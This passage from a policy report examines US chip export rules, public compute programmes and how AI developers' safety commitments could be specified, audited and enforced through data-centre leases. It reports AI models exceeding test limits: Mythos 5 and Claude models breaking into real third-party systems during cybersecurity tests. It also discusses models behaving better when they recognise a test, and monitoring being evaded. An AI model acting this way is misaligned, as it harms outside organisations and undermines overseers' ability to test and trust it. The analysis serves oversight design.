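3. **Decision.** A committee from the State, Defense, Energy and Commerce Departments reviews the application and may inspect the site first. If it approves, BIS sends a letter setting conditions, such as refusing access to anyone working for a blacklisted organisation.
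4. **Shipment.** The company certifies to its supplier how it will use the chips and that it will follow the rules. The supplier can then ship without new licences, but the chips must stay at the company's approved sites.
5. **Supervision.** Twice a year the company reports which chips it holds, who its customers are and what they do with the computing power. American officials can check the records on site, and BIS can suspend or revoke the status.

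The fast track is conditional, and a company that declines the conditions can still apply for ordinary licences. Some of the duties are fairly easy to check, since an inspector can count the chips in a building. Checking who the customers are is harder, because someone in Beijing can rent the chips over the internet through a company registered elsewhere.

BIS expected only ten applications. It changed the scheme within four months, so there was little time to learn whether companies would keep their promises.

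### The diffusion rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS built Validated End User status into a system for the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, warned that AI models could help people without specialist training make chemical or biological weapons. It sorted countries into three tiers:

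| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18, including Britain, Japan and Germany | Almost unlimited for companies based there |
| Middle | Most of the world, including the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India and Singapore | The equivalent of about 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, not counting small orders |
| Restricted | China, Russia, Iran and others under arms embargoes | BIS would normally refuse a licence |

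A company could exceed a middle-tier country's limit by gaining one of two kinds of status. Universal status was for companies based in the United States or a close ally. One approval would cover their data centres in many countries, but they could put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country and no more than 25% outside the allied group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

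National status would have let each company based in the middle tier install the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in a country by the end of 2027. Both kinds of status required security at the level of FedRAMP High, one of the standards proposed for Special Compute Zones. The rule also required licences to export the unpublished weights of some of the most advanced models.

The reward was much larger than a few months' head start. A company in Abu Dhabi that wanted 100,000 chips couldn't get them under the country's ordinary limit, however long it waited, so it had a strong reason to pay for the security. But the offer was valuable only because BIS would hold everyone else to the limit. Faster permits for everyone weaken a domestic bargain in the same way, because companies no longer need to make safety commitments to get them.

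No company ever had to comply with the rule. Its main duties were due to begin on 15 May 2025, and some security conditions in January 2026. On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The administration argued that the rule would burden American companies and offend the many countries in the middle tier.

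The administration promised a replacement, but in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, told Congress that it no longer planned one, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). BIS had not deleted all of the original rule either. That month the regulations still required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, but BIS enforced this only for certain countries and for companies with headquarters or parent companies in places such as China.

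### Chip deals with the Gulf

Two days after the withdrawal, the United States and the Emirates announced a technology cooperation framework. The Emirates committed to protecting American technology from diversion to forbidden users or places. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that, in return, the United States would let the country import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. Many would go to a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with a one-gigawatt computing cluster developed by the local company G42 and American partners.

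Export approvals lagged behind the announced plans. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. Earlier on the day of the authorisation, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000, so the approval covered about 6% of its plan. Morgan Lewis reports that some companies in the Emirates built their own compliance systems to meet American demands on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion.

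In July 2026 BIS went further and stopped requiring licences for approved buyers in the Emirates. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists them: the country's government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI but not Anthropic. Other companies can apply, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, considering each applicant's record and ability to comply.

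BIS estimated that the whole rule, which also covers military and industrial goods, would save 25 hours of paperwork a year, worth $950. The main benefit to an approved company is that no official can delay or refuse its next order of chips.

The checks are lighter than under the 2024 scheme. BIS keeps an export control officer in the Emirates, and approved companies still can't use the chips for prohibited purposes or pass them to prohibited users. But the rule sets no security standard for their data centres and doesn't require regular reports on their customers. The two governments may have agreed on these requirements separately, but the buyer no longer needs a licence, so BIS can't use one to impose conditions.

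The main dispute is about China. Freifeld reports that officials had argued over G42's earlier licences partly because the company might serve Chinese customers, and a former Commerce Department official said the new rule did not allow for that debate. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reported concerns about diversion but no proven case of it.

Warren also objected that a member of the Emirati royal family behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to the Trump family. BIS promised to "favorably review" licence applications involving another Emirati company, MGX, which had used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). These links give outsiders a reason to doubt that security alone decided who got easier access, though they don't show that anyone diverted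 a chip.

Saudi Arabia has no similar exemption, although Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati rule to become the template for other partners. Some American systems are running there, but most of the 600,000 chips are still only planned. In August 2026 Humain and its partners announced that data centre equipment with AMD's MI355X chips was serving customers, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October Humain announced plans for about 27,000 more Nvidia chips and up to 84 megawatts of capacity. An unnamed American customer would use 50 of those megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

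The American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025, offers government support to groups of companies that sell chips, models and applications abroad as a package. The packages must include measures to secure the AI systems. The programme can help a foreign customer pay for a data centre, but sellers must still obey export controls and get a licence where the rules still require one.

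### Conditional sales to China

In January 2026 BIS opened a route for Chinese buyers, whom the 2024 scheme had excluded. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips case by case, where previously they would normally have refused. The seller must show that:

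- the exports won't delay orders from American customers;
- total shipments of the chip to China and Macau won't exceed half of those to customers in the United States;
- the buyer has adequate physical security and screens its customers, including those who would use the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment before it leaves.

The laboratory test is the most precise check in any of these arrangements. The laboratory must have no financial interest in the sale, and it tests whether the chips are as powerful as the seller claims. But the test can't show what happens to the chips in China. Checking that depends on the buyer's own screening and on what American officials can find out.

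In November 2026, the United States approved sales of Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to a Financial Times report cited in Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026).

Hidden links to China are a problem in other countries too. Reuters' *US to blacklist Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal, source says* (2026) reports that the United States was preparing to blacklist Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, over its ties to an espionage investigation. Its controlling shareholder is alleged to be a Chinese spy. The case shows why the 2024 application included questions about a company's relationships as well as its physical security, though it isn't evidence that Megaspeed sent chips to China.

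According to Mondaq, BIS reminded exporters in May 2026 that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence even if it operates in Singapore or Malaysia. The exporter still has to find out who controls the buyer. Under the diffusion rule, a large buyer in Singapore would usually have had to satisfy American officials before receiving the chips.

### Who may use the chips, but not what models may do

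The four sets of rules differ a great deal in strictness, but all of them concern theft, diversion or supply:

| Rule | What the buyer gains | Duties against theft or diversion | Duties about model behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validated End User, 2024 | No separate licence for each shipment | Site security, customer lists, regular reports, inspections | None |
| Diffusion rule, 2025 | More chips than the country's ordinary limit | High security standards, limits on where chips go | None |
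| Emirates rule, 2026 | No licence | Vetting before approval, bans on certain users and purposes | None |
| China rule, 2026 | Case-by-case review | Customer screening, site security, testing of chips | None |

Suppose an approved company in Abu Dhabi rents its chips to an American developer, which trains a model that can explain how to make a dangerous virus. The chips are where they should be, no one has stolen the weights, and the customer isn't on a blacklist. If the developer wasn't knowingly helping a weapons programme, it could release the model untested without either company breaking any of these duties.

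The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the diffusion rule partly by what a dangerous model could help people do, but its remedy was to keep chips and model weights away from people it didn't trust. That makes sense if the main danger is a hostile government, but it does little to stop a trusted company from making a dangerous mistake.

The 2024 scheme came closest to a safety duty, because BIS asked companies to report what their customers did with the computing power. BIS could have built on this by requiring data centre companies to report very large training runs and developers to let CAISI test the resulting models, but it would have needed a way to bind the developers as well as the data centre companies. Biden's order on federal sites had a similar gap.

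### Time on public machines

An agency that lends out its own supercomputer can read a proposal before granting time and cut off a user who breaks the terms. But public programmes in the United States, Britain and Europe mostly use these powers to decide who gets access and for what kind of work.

The National Science Foundation's National AI Research Resource pilot gives American researchers and teachers computing time and other tools supplied by government agencies and companies. Applicants propose a project and accept the provider's terms of use. The first call for proposals favoured research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. This supported safety research, but choosing a safety topic does not commit a researcher to testing a model for dangerous abilities before publishing it.

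Trump's Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, is meant to combine the Energy Department's supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one research platform. The order behind it again imposes security duties. It calls for vetting users and for strict cybersecurity, and requires outside partners to follow rules on classified information and exports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the 24 organisations that signed agreements to take part in December 2025. Frontier developers can contribute more to the project through their models and expertise than they can gain from its computers.

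Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Researchers and smaller companies apply for time, usually for a particular project. The government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, can also use the resource for its safety work, but safety testing is not a general condition of access.

The European Union's AI factories combine public supercomputers with technical help, and offer computing time to researchers, startups and small companies. Its planned gigafactories would be much larger, with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Companies that release general-purpose models in Europe already have to follow the AI Act, so a promise to obey it in exchange for computing time would add little.

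None of these programmes is likely to change what a frontier developer does. A one-gigawatt site filled with H100s would have about 200 times as many chips as Isambard-AI. Even a European gigafactory would be much smaller than the largest private data centres that opened in 2026, and the developer would have to share it.

Smaller companies are easier to influence. The French developer Mistral used a European public supercomputer to help make its first model in 2023. A startup without rich investors might accept a good deal of testing in exchange for free computing time.

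Conditions on public computing time may also catch a risk that frontier laws miss. A university team that California's SB 53 does not cover could use genetic data to train a fairly small model that would still help someone design a pathogen. If the team needed public computing time, the agency providing it could require a safety review before the team published the model's weights. This condition would affect few people and would probably add more safety than a promise from a large company that already tests its models.

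### How long the conditions last

In January 2025 the law firm Gibson Dunn told clients in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* that the concerns behind the diffusion rule would continue to motivate Trump's officials. This was partly right. The new administration dropped the rule's tiers and limits, but it still asked Gulf companies to guard against diversion and suppliers of Chinese buyers to screen their customers. Security duties seem able to survive a change of government in some form when both parties fear the same rival. Duties about model behaviour have less of this bipartisan support, and Biden's agreement on model evaluations ended with his order.

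The details of a condition are much easier to change. BIS issued the 2024 scheme and both 2026 rules without first asking for public comment, as export control law allows, and a later administration can change them the same way.

Companies can also lose a benefit for reasons other than a breach. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would end an older form of Validated End User status for Samsung's and SK Hynix's chip plants in China. It called the arrangement a loophole and didn't base the decision on a breach by either company. A developer that expects to lose its reward even if it keeps its promises has less reason to spend money on keeping them.

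Under the 2024 rule, a company's duties could also end without anyone repealing them. If BIS stopped requiring a licence for particular chips, the company no longer had to follow the conditions it had accepted on them, even for chips it had already received. A lease for an American data centre could have the same weakness if its security duties depended on a special permit that Congress later abolished. It would be safer to write the duties into the contract so that they last as long as the developer uses the site.

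Commercial and diplomatic interests can weaken conditions even under the same government. A rule freed G42 from licences only eight months after 35,000 chips were authorised for it. BIS cited the Emirates' export controls, but also their help against Iran and their investments of over $1 trillion in the United States. Such interests make it hard for Washington to punish a country for a lapse at one data centre.

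The Emirati rule has one useful safeguard. The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, so officials must decide whether to continue the benefit. But under the rule, the two companies must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again, and the phrase is left undefined. The rule would protect the public better if renewal depended on an inspection of the companies' security.

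Congress may soon restrict the administration's power to bargain with chips. On 3 December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add three chip-control bills to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. One would ban sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. If it passes, the administration could not offer those chips to Chinese buyers in exchange for better security or a trade deal, but it could still decide what to ask of buyers in the Gulf.

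## Whether safety commitments can be defined and checked

A promise "to develop AI responsibly" is much harder to check than a building's electricity use or chip count, because no one has said what would break it. A usable permit condition states which company must act, what it must do, by when, and what evidence an inspector will ask to see, but for AI even identifying the right company is difficult.

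### Which duties follow the building

Suppose the Energy Department leases land to a property company, which builds a data centre and runs its power and cooling. A cloud company rents the building and fills it with chips. An AI developer rents the chips and spends four months training a model, then copies the finished weights to 200 other data centres, where customers use the model.

The department has a contract only with the property company. That company can promise to fence the site, vet its guards and electricians, check imported equipment and report break-ins. The cloud company controls who can log in to the machines, so it has to make the promises about networks and access. Neither can promise to test the model, and the property company may not know that the model exists.

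Protecting the weights takes all three companies. If the site is well secured but one of the other 200 data centres is not, a thief will go there instead. Requirements for locks and staff vetting can therefore apply to the building, but the duty to protect the weights has to apply to the developer for every copy. So do the duties to test models, report their misbehaviour, follow a safety framework and accept audits. If the developer retrained the model in Texas before releasing it, a duty limited to work done on federal land might not cover the version that customers use.

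Biden's order could leave a developer that rented its machines outside the evaluation agreement. The agreement was only a "memorandum of understanding", according to the Federal Register, and such memoranda often create no enforceable duty. A better lease would forbid the property company to admit anyone who trains or runs frontier models unless they have signed a separate contract with the government. That contract would cover all the developer's frontier models for as long as it used the site. Developers would dislike accepting duties across their whole business in exchange for one faster site, but a narrower contract would be easy to avoid.

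Once an agreement binds the right company, five common duties could be worded as follows. A "covered model" here is any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (the threshold in California's SB 53), or a modified version of one.

| Duty | Possible wording | What an inspector would check |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights | The developer will protect every copy of a covered model's weights to security level three from the start of training, and to level four by a stated date. | A list of every place that holds the weights, access logs, and the results of attacks staged by a government team |
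| Testing before release | The developer will give CAISI access to each covered model, with and without its safeguards, at least 30 days before releasing it or using it widely inside the company. | Dated access records, and technical evidence that the tested and released versions match |
| Reporting incidents | The developer will search its records every month for the listed kinds of incident, and report each one within 72 hours of finding it. | The search method, and a sample of records that the inspector chooses |
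| Following a framework | The developer will follow its safety framework as it stood on the day of signing, and weaken it only with the agency's consent. | Records of release decisions, compared with the framework's rules |
| Accepting audits | Each year the developer will admit an auditor from the agency's list, who will examine the whole company and send the agency an unredacted report. | The report, and the auditor's list of any requests that the developer refused |

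### Protecting weights to a stated level

The security levels come from RAND's 2024 study of how to protect model weights. RAND defined each level by the strongest attacker a company at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
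| 3 | A crime syndicate or a disloyal employee | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers on an ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A lease can state a requirement in a few words by citing a level on the scale, but an inspector can't observe a level directly, because it is a prediction about an attack that hasn't happened. Inspectors can check for specific measures, such as strict limits on who may copy the weights, and they can stage attacks. A staged attack is much better at exposing weak security than at confirming strong security. If five government hackers get in within a month, the company has failed at level three. If the hackers don't get in, inspectors have learned little about level four, where the attacker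 could put a hundred people to work for a year.

Nevo considered level five out of reach in 2025 for any facility in full use, and there is little public evidence of how close companies have since come to the upper levels. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note that thieves have taken AI research from at least two frontier developers. They think many similar thefts are probably not publicly known.

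Federal rules have not filled the gap. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) found no federal requirement for background checks on people with access to AI data centres, though sites that host federal systems must follow FedRAMP's rules. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for high-security data centre standards, but the government had not produced them by June 2026. An agency that wanted to require level four in a lease would therefore have to write much of the test itself.

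Level three is a more realistic starting point, since the measures against criminals and disloyal employees are mostly familiar. The cost is hard to estimate. The American Security Project thinks that closing the gaps in cyber and physical defences will take at least $2 billion of extra spending by 2030. That is small compared with the $14 billion that the building and equipment for one gigawatt can cost. But the estimate mainly covers keeping data centres running through attacks and power failures, so stopping spies could cost much more.

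A company could technically meet this duty by securing only the building that inspectors visit. Brundage and colleagues describe developers that protect the product their customers see but leave training systems or weight storage exposed. Some developers also give custom weights to a customer, who keeps them in its own data centre, so the inspector should begin with a list of every copy of the weights.

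### Testing before release

A duty to give testers access is fairly easy to check, because CAISI either received the model by the deadline or did not. OpenAI and Anthropic already give CAISI access to major new models before and after release, under voluntary agreements signed in August 2024. A lease would prevent a company from withdrawing from such an arrangement.

The kind of access outside evaluators get matters as much as the date they get it. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators could use a model only as an ordinary customer would. A few projects with government institutes had included access to models' written reasoning or the company's internal documents. If a contract required only "access", a developer could comply by giving evaluators the same access as customers.

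The developer could also comply and still keep testers away from its most dangerous system. If the duty applied only to public releases, it would miss models kept for a company's own staff. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered an internal model called Model 2 that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, then the company's strongest named model. A developer might also give testers one version and later connect it to new tools or loosen its filters, which can change what it can do.

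Even an honest developer can't guarantee a realistic test, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave better as a result. The Anthropic report lists as a limitation that this awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

Government tests can also do harm. In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately enabled. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows internet access as standard in such tests. A contract should specify how testers will isolate the model and who is responsible if it acts outside the exercise.

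A duty to pass the tests would be far harder to write. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns against talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before there is a science to support it. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and a good benchmark score may only mean that the model learned in training to do well on that benchmark. Tests for specific abilities, such as writing working attack code, are more mature, and an agency could set a pass mark for some of them. But it couldn't honestly certify that the whole model was safe.

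### Reporting incidents

If the reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, a company that never looks for incidents will have none to report. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

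Anthropic had found those cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts. Staff identified them in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and a scan of them revealed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic could have fully complied with a rule allowing 72 hours from discovery to report an incident, even though this one went undetected for about seven months.

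The company then screened roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other cases as serious. A large developer can evidently search on this scale when AI does most of the reading, so a monthly search is a reasonable requirement. But a developer's own model is not an ideal judge of its own misbehaviour, so inspectors should read some of the records themselves.

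A company could still avoid reporting serious events by classifying them as minor. To prevent this, the contract should list the events that count as serious, such as stolen weights, unauthorised access to someone else's system, or a model disabling its own monitoring. The building's operator needs a separate duty to report intrusions at the site, because no general rule requires it. The American Security Project found that agencies and the public rarely hear about these intrusions.

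SB 53 already requires large developers to report the most serious incidents, so the contract would add most by requiring them to search for incidents and report more types of incident.

### Following a published framework

A safety framework sets out which dangers a company will measure and what it will do if a model becomes too dangerous. A framework takes little effort to write, and a developer that is free to change its framework can always comply with it. The Anthropic report records that the company had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons since its previous report. The changes may have been improvements, but an agency that had only required Anthropic to follow its own framework would have had no say in them.

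Freezing the framework on the day of signing would restrict a company with strict rules more than one with vague rules, so developers would have a reason to make their frameworks vaguer before applying. The agency can avoid this by setting minimum contents for frameworks, including which abilities to test for and what must happen when a model has them.

It also matters who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the report's indicators.

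METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. If a permit depended on staying below such a threshold, say 2, an inspector who suspected a breach might have to prove that the true value was 2.03 rather than 1.97. A more practical rule would let an outside evaluator decide, and would require the extra precautions as soon as the evaluator found it plausible that the threshold had been crossed.

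### What outside auditors can establish

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest, they assume the company may be trying to cheat.

| Assurance | What auditors get | What they could still miss | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
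| Limited | A few weeks or months with one system and some internal documents | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| Moderate | Several months, with internal records, staff interviews and repeats of the company's own tests | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| High | Several years of full access to models, and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring or the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
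| Very high | Continuous checks designed to catch cheating, including surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates are estimates from January 2026, and the last two assumed that large investments would begin soon.

Audit fees are trivial for a frontier developer. By the Carnegie study's figures, a $1 million audit costs about as much as a two-hour delay to a one-gigawatt data centre. Developers are more likely to object to the staff time audits require and the risk that an auditor will leak their secrets.

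An audit can correctly find that a developer's main chatbot is well controlled and still mislead, because the same company may have an internal research model with wider permissions or a customer-specific version with fewer safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents working inside their companies. The pilot shows that several rivals will accept some outside scrutiny at the same time.

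In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of later tests, but found the company's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR couldn't have done this useful review from a public summary alone.

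The October review covered misalignment, the danger that models will pursue aims their developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged the risk to be probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

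Access has since become much deeper. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to that of employees. The company had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Six METR staff joined the arrangement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

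But deeper access didn't give the public more evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that the redactions mattered, but outsiders have to trust its judgement. A permit agency could avoid this by receiving the full report in confidence, which is why the suggested wording asks for an unredacted copy.

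Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the arrangement is close to worthless as oversight because METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR has disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some AI company employees.

The complaint about revocable authority is the strongest of these, and a binding contract would largely resolve it. The agency could also choose the auditor and require a gap before anyone moves between an auditor and a developer. But it couldn't quickly increase the number of people who know how to audit developers. The proposal for assurance levels shows how small the field is. It describes an earlier METR review of Anthropic as one of the first limited audits, and three of its co-authors work at METR.

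### Checking through the chips

Chips that could report how a company used them would make many of these duties easier to check. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe four possibilities:

- A chip could produce a tamper-resistant record of the computing it has done, which would help expose an undeclared training run.
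- Encrypted links between chips could show how many are working together, and limit the number if the rules required it.
- A chip could prove roughly where it is, so that an exporter would know if someone had moved it to China.
- A chip could stop working unless a government or another authority renewed its licence.

These mechanisms could track a model more easily than a site inspection can, provided that every data centre running it had suitable chips, but they would reveal less about the model's behaviour. For example, a chip could report that a developer had used 10²⁶ operations to train a model, but not whether the model would help someone make a virus.

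The designs also have to withstand attacks by a well-funded owner that keeps the chip in its own building. O'Gara and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, along with protecting companies' secrets, making the features work on different types of chips and allowing enough time to build them in. Their paper came from a 2024 workshop, but Brundage and colleagues still considered strong hardware checks infeasible in January 2026. By then, Anthropic and Britain's AISI had tried a system that lets outsiders evaluate a model while each side keeps its data private, but only with small models that weren't in commercial use.

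### What an agency could require now

An agency could sign a contract today that requires a developer to give testers access, report incidents and undergo limited audits. Each of these can have a deadline, and an outsider can check whether the developer met it. The agency could probably also require moderate audits of the largest developers, if it can find enough qualified auditors.

Level three security is ready to use as a commitment if the agency writes down the measures it expects and has a team to test the site by attacking it. Level four should be a target with a set date, and the government should help develop the test for it. Requiring a company to follow a safety framework is worthwhile only if the agency sets the framework's minimum contents and someone outside the company judges the thresholds.

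Developers should not yet get faster permits in exchange for level five security, proof from the chips themselves or a general promise that a model is safe. A developer could make any of these commitments sincerely and open its data centre two years early, but no inspector could tell whether it had kept the commitment.

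## Whether a broken commitment can be punished

A developer gets most of what a conditional fast track offers on the day its data centre opens, but its duties run for years afterwards. Before construction starts, an agency can refuse to sign the lease. Once the site is running, it has only the penalties in the contract. (Drug companies that win early approval by promising further trials are in a similar position.)

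Losing the site would hurt the developer more by then, since about $14 billion of its building and equipment would stand on land it doesn't own. But eviction is so drastic that the developer may doubt that any official would order it over one missed test. The agency needs smaller penalties that it would be willing to use.

Suppose the one-gigawatt site from the opening example opens in 2029. In 2031 the developer finishes a new model, CAISI asks for a month to test it, and a rival is about to release something similar. The developer refuses the test and releases the model. If releasing a month earlier is worth $400 million to the company, a $500 million penalty would have deterred it, provided it was sure it would have to pay. If it thought the agency had only a 50% chance of collecting, the penalty would have had to exceed $800 million.

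### Seven ways to keep some leverage

The table shows how each of seven contract devices would apply to the refused test. The amounts for the bond, the damages and the clawback are invented, and the other figures are based on the Carnegie study's estimates of the cost of delay.

| Device | What the agency does in 2031 | Cost to the developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties completed before approval | Nothing | None | Can't cover models that don't exist yet |
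| Approval in stages | Holds back the last 250 megawatts for four months | About $450–590 million | Ends when the last stage opens |
| Renewable lease | Warns that it may not renew in 2034 | Possibly billions, but three years away | Makes the site harder to finance |
| Bond | Takes the money | $500 million at once | A rich company may treat it as a fee |
| Damages fixed in advance | Charges $20 million for each day of a month's delay | $600 million | A court may call it a penalty and refuse to enforce it |
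| Clawback | Demands repayment for the time saved | $1.6 billion | Needs an agreed price for time |
| Loss of future access | Bars the company from the next federal site | About $5.4 billion if that site would save a year | Costs nothing if the company can build as fast in Texas |

Requiring companies to meet a commitment before approval works better for security than for testing. Government hackers can attack the site's systems before the agency lets the company switch on the power, and the company has a strong reason to fix what they find quickly while it waits for that permission.

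With staged approval, the agency might divide the site into four blocks of 250 megawatts and open each one only if the developer has kept its promises so far. The threat of withholding a block works while the developer is still expanding. The agency could prolong its leverage by holding back the last block for years, but that would withhold computing power the programme is meant to provide.

A short lease gives the agency a regular chance to check the developer's record. It also makes lenders nervous, because they may be financing a building that the company could lose after five years. They would probably prefer renewal to depend on a few objective facts, such as whether CAISI had received each model on time, rather than on an official's judgement.

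A bond is a sum that a bank or insurer promises to pay the agency if the developer breaks the contract. Mining companies on federal land already have to provide similar guarantees for the cost of cleaning up their sites. If the insurer charged 1% a year, a $500 million bond would cost the developer $5 million a year, which is little for a site that might earn nearly $2 billion a month. The agency could collect the money first, and the developer would have to sue to get it back.

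Damages fixed in advance are easier to challenge in court. American judges generally enforce them when they are a reasonable forecast of the harm, but not when they are meant to punish. In *Priebe & Sons v. United States* (1947), the Supreme Court refused to make a supplier of dried eggs pay for a late inspection that had caused the government no loss. Refusing a model test may also cause no loss, or it may contribute to a disaster. Courts tend to accept rougher estimates when harm is hard to measure, but Congress could remove the doubt by setting a civil fine in law.

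Clawback would require the contract to put a price on the two years. If the parties valued them at $2 billion and cancelled a tenth of that for each year of good behaviour, the developer would owe $1.6 billion in 2031. That is far less than the $10 billion or more that the two years are probably worth, so a developer that meant to keep its promises might well agree.

The most practical combination is probably to inspect security before the site opens, approve capacity in stages, and hold a bond after that. The bond should grow with each breach so that a developer can't just pay to skip every test.

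### Whether the government would switch off a site

By 2031 the site might be running models for the Energy Department's laboratories, military planners and several hospitals. Closing it would interrupt their work to punish a company for something that may not have harmed anyone. It would also hurt other tenants that had kept their promises.

The federal government increasingly depends on these companies. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Biden's order on federal sites would have required developers to sell the government access to their models. An agency that bargains for such access makes its threat of closure less credible.

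The agency could avoid most of the harm by suspending only the developer's right to train new models at the site, while letting it keep serving customers with existing ones. The developer would then lose some of the lead over its rivals that it gained by refusing the test. The government could also keep contracts with a second supplier so that it could move its own work there.

### Where the legal power comes from

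Leases give the government its firmest legal basis for punishing a broken commitment. The Constitution gives Congress nearly complete power over federal land, as the AI Now Institute notes, and Congress has delegated much of it to the departments. The Defense Department can revoke a lease at any time unless its secretary agrees to omit that power from the lease, which a developer about to spend billions would surely request. The Energy Department can set lease terms it considers appropriate for national security or the public interest. On land the Bureau of Land Management controls, the law requires a clause that lets the government, after notice and a hearing, suspend or end the arrangement if the user breaks its terms.

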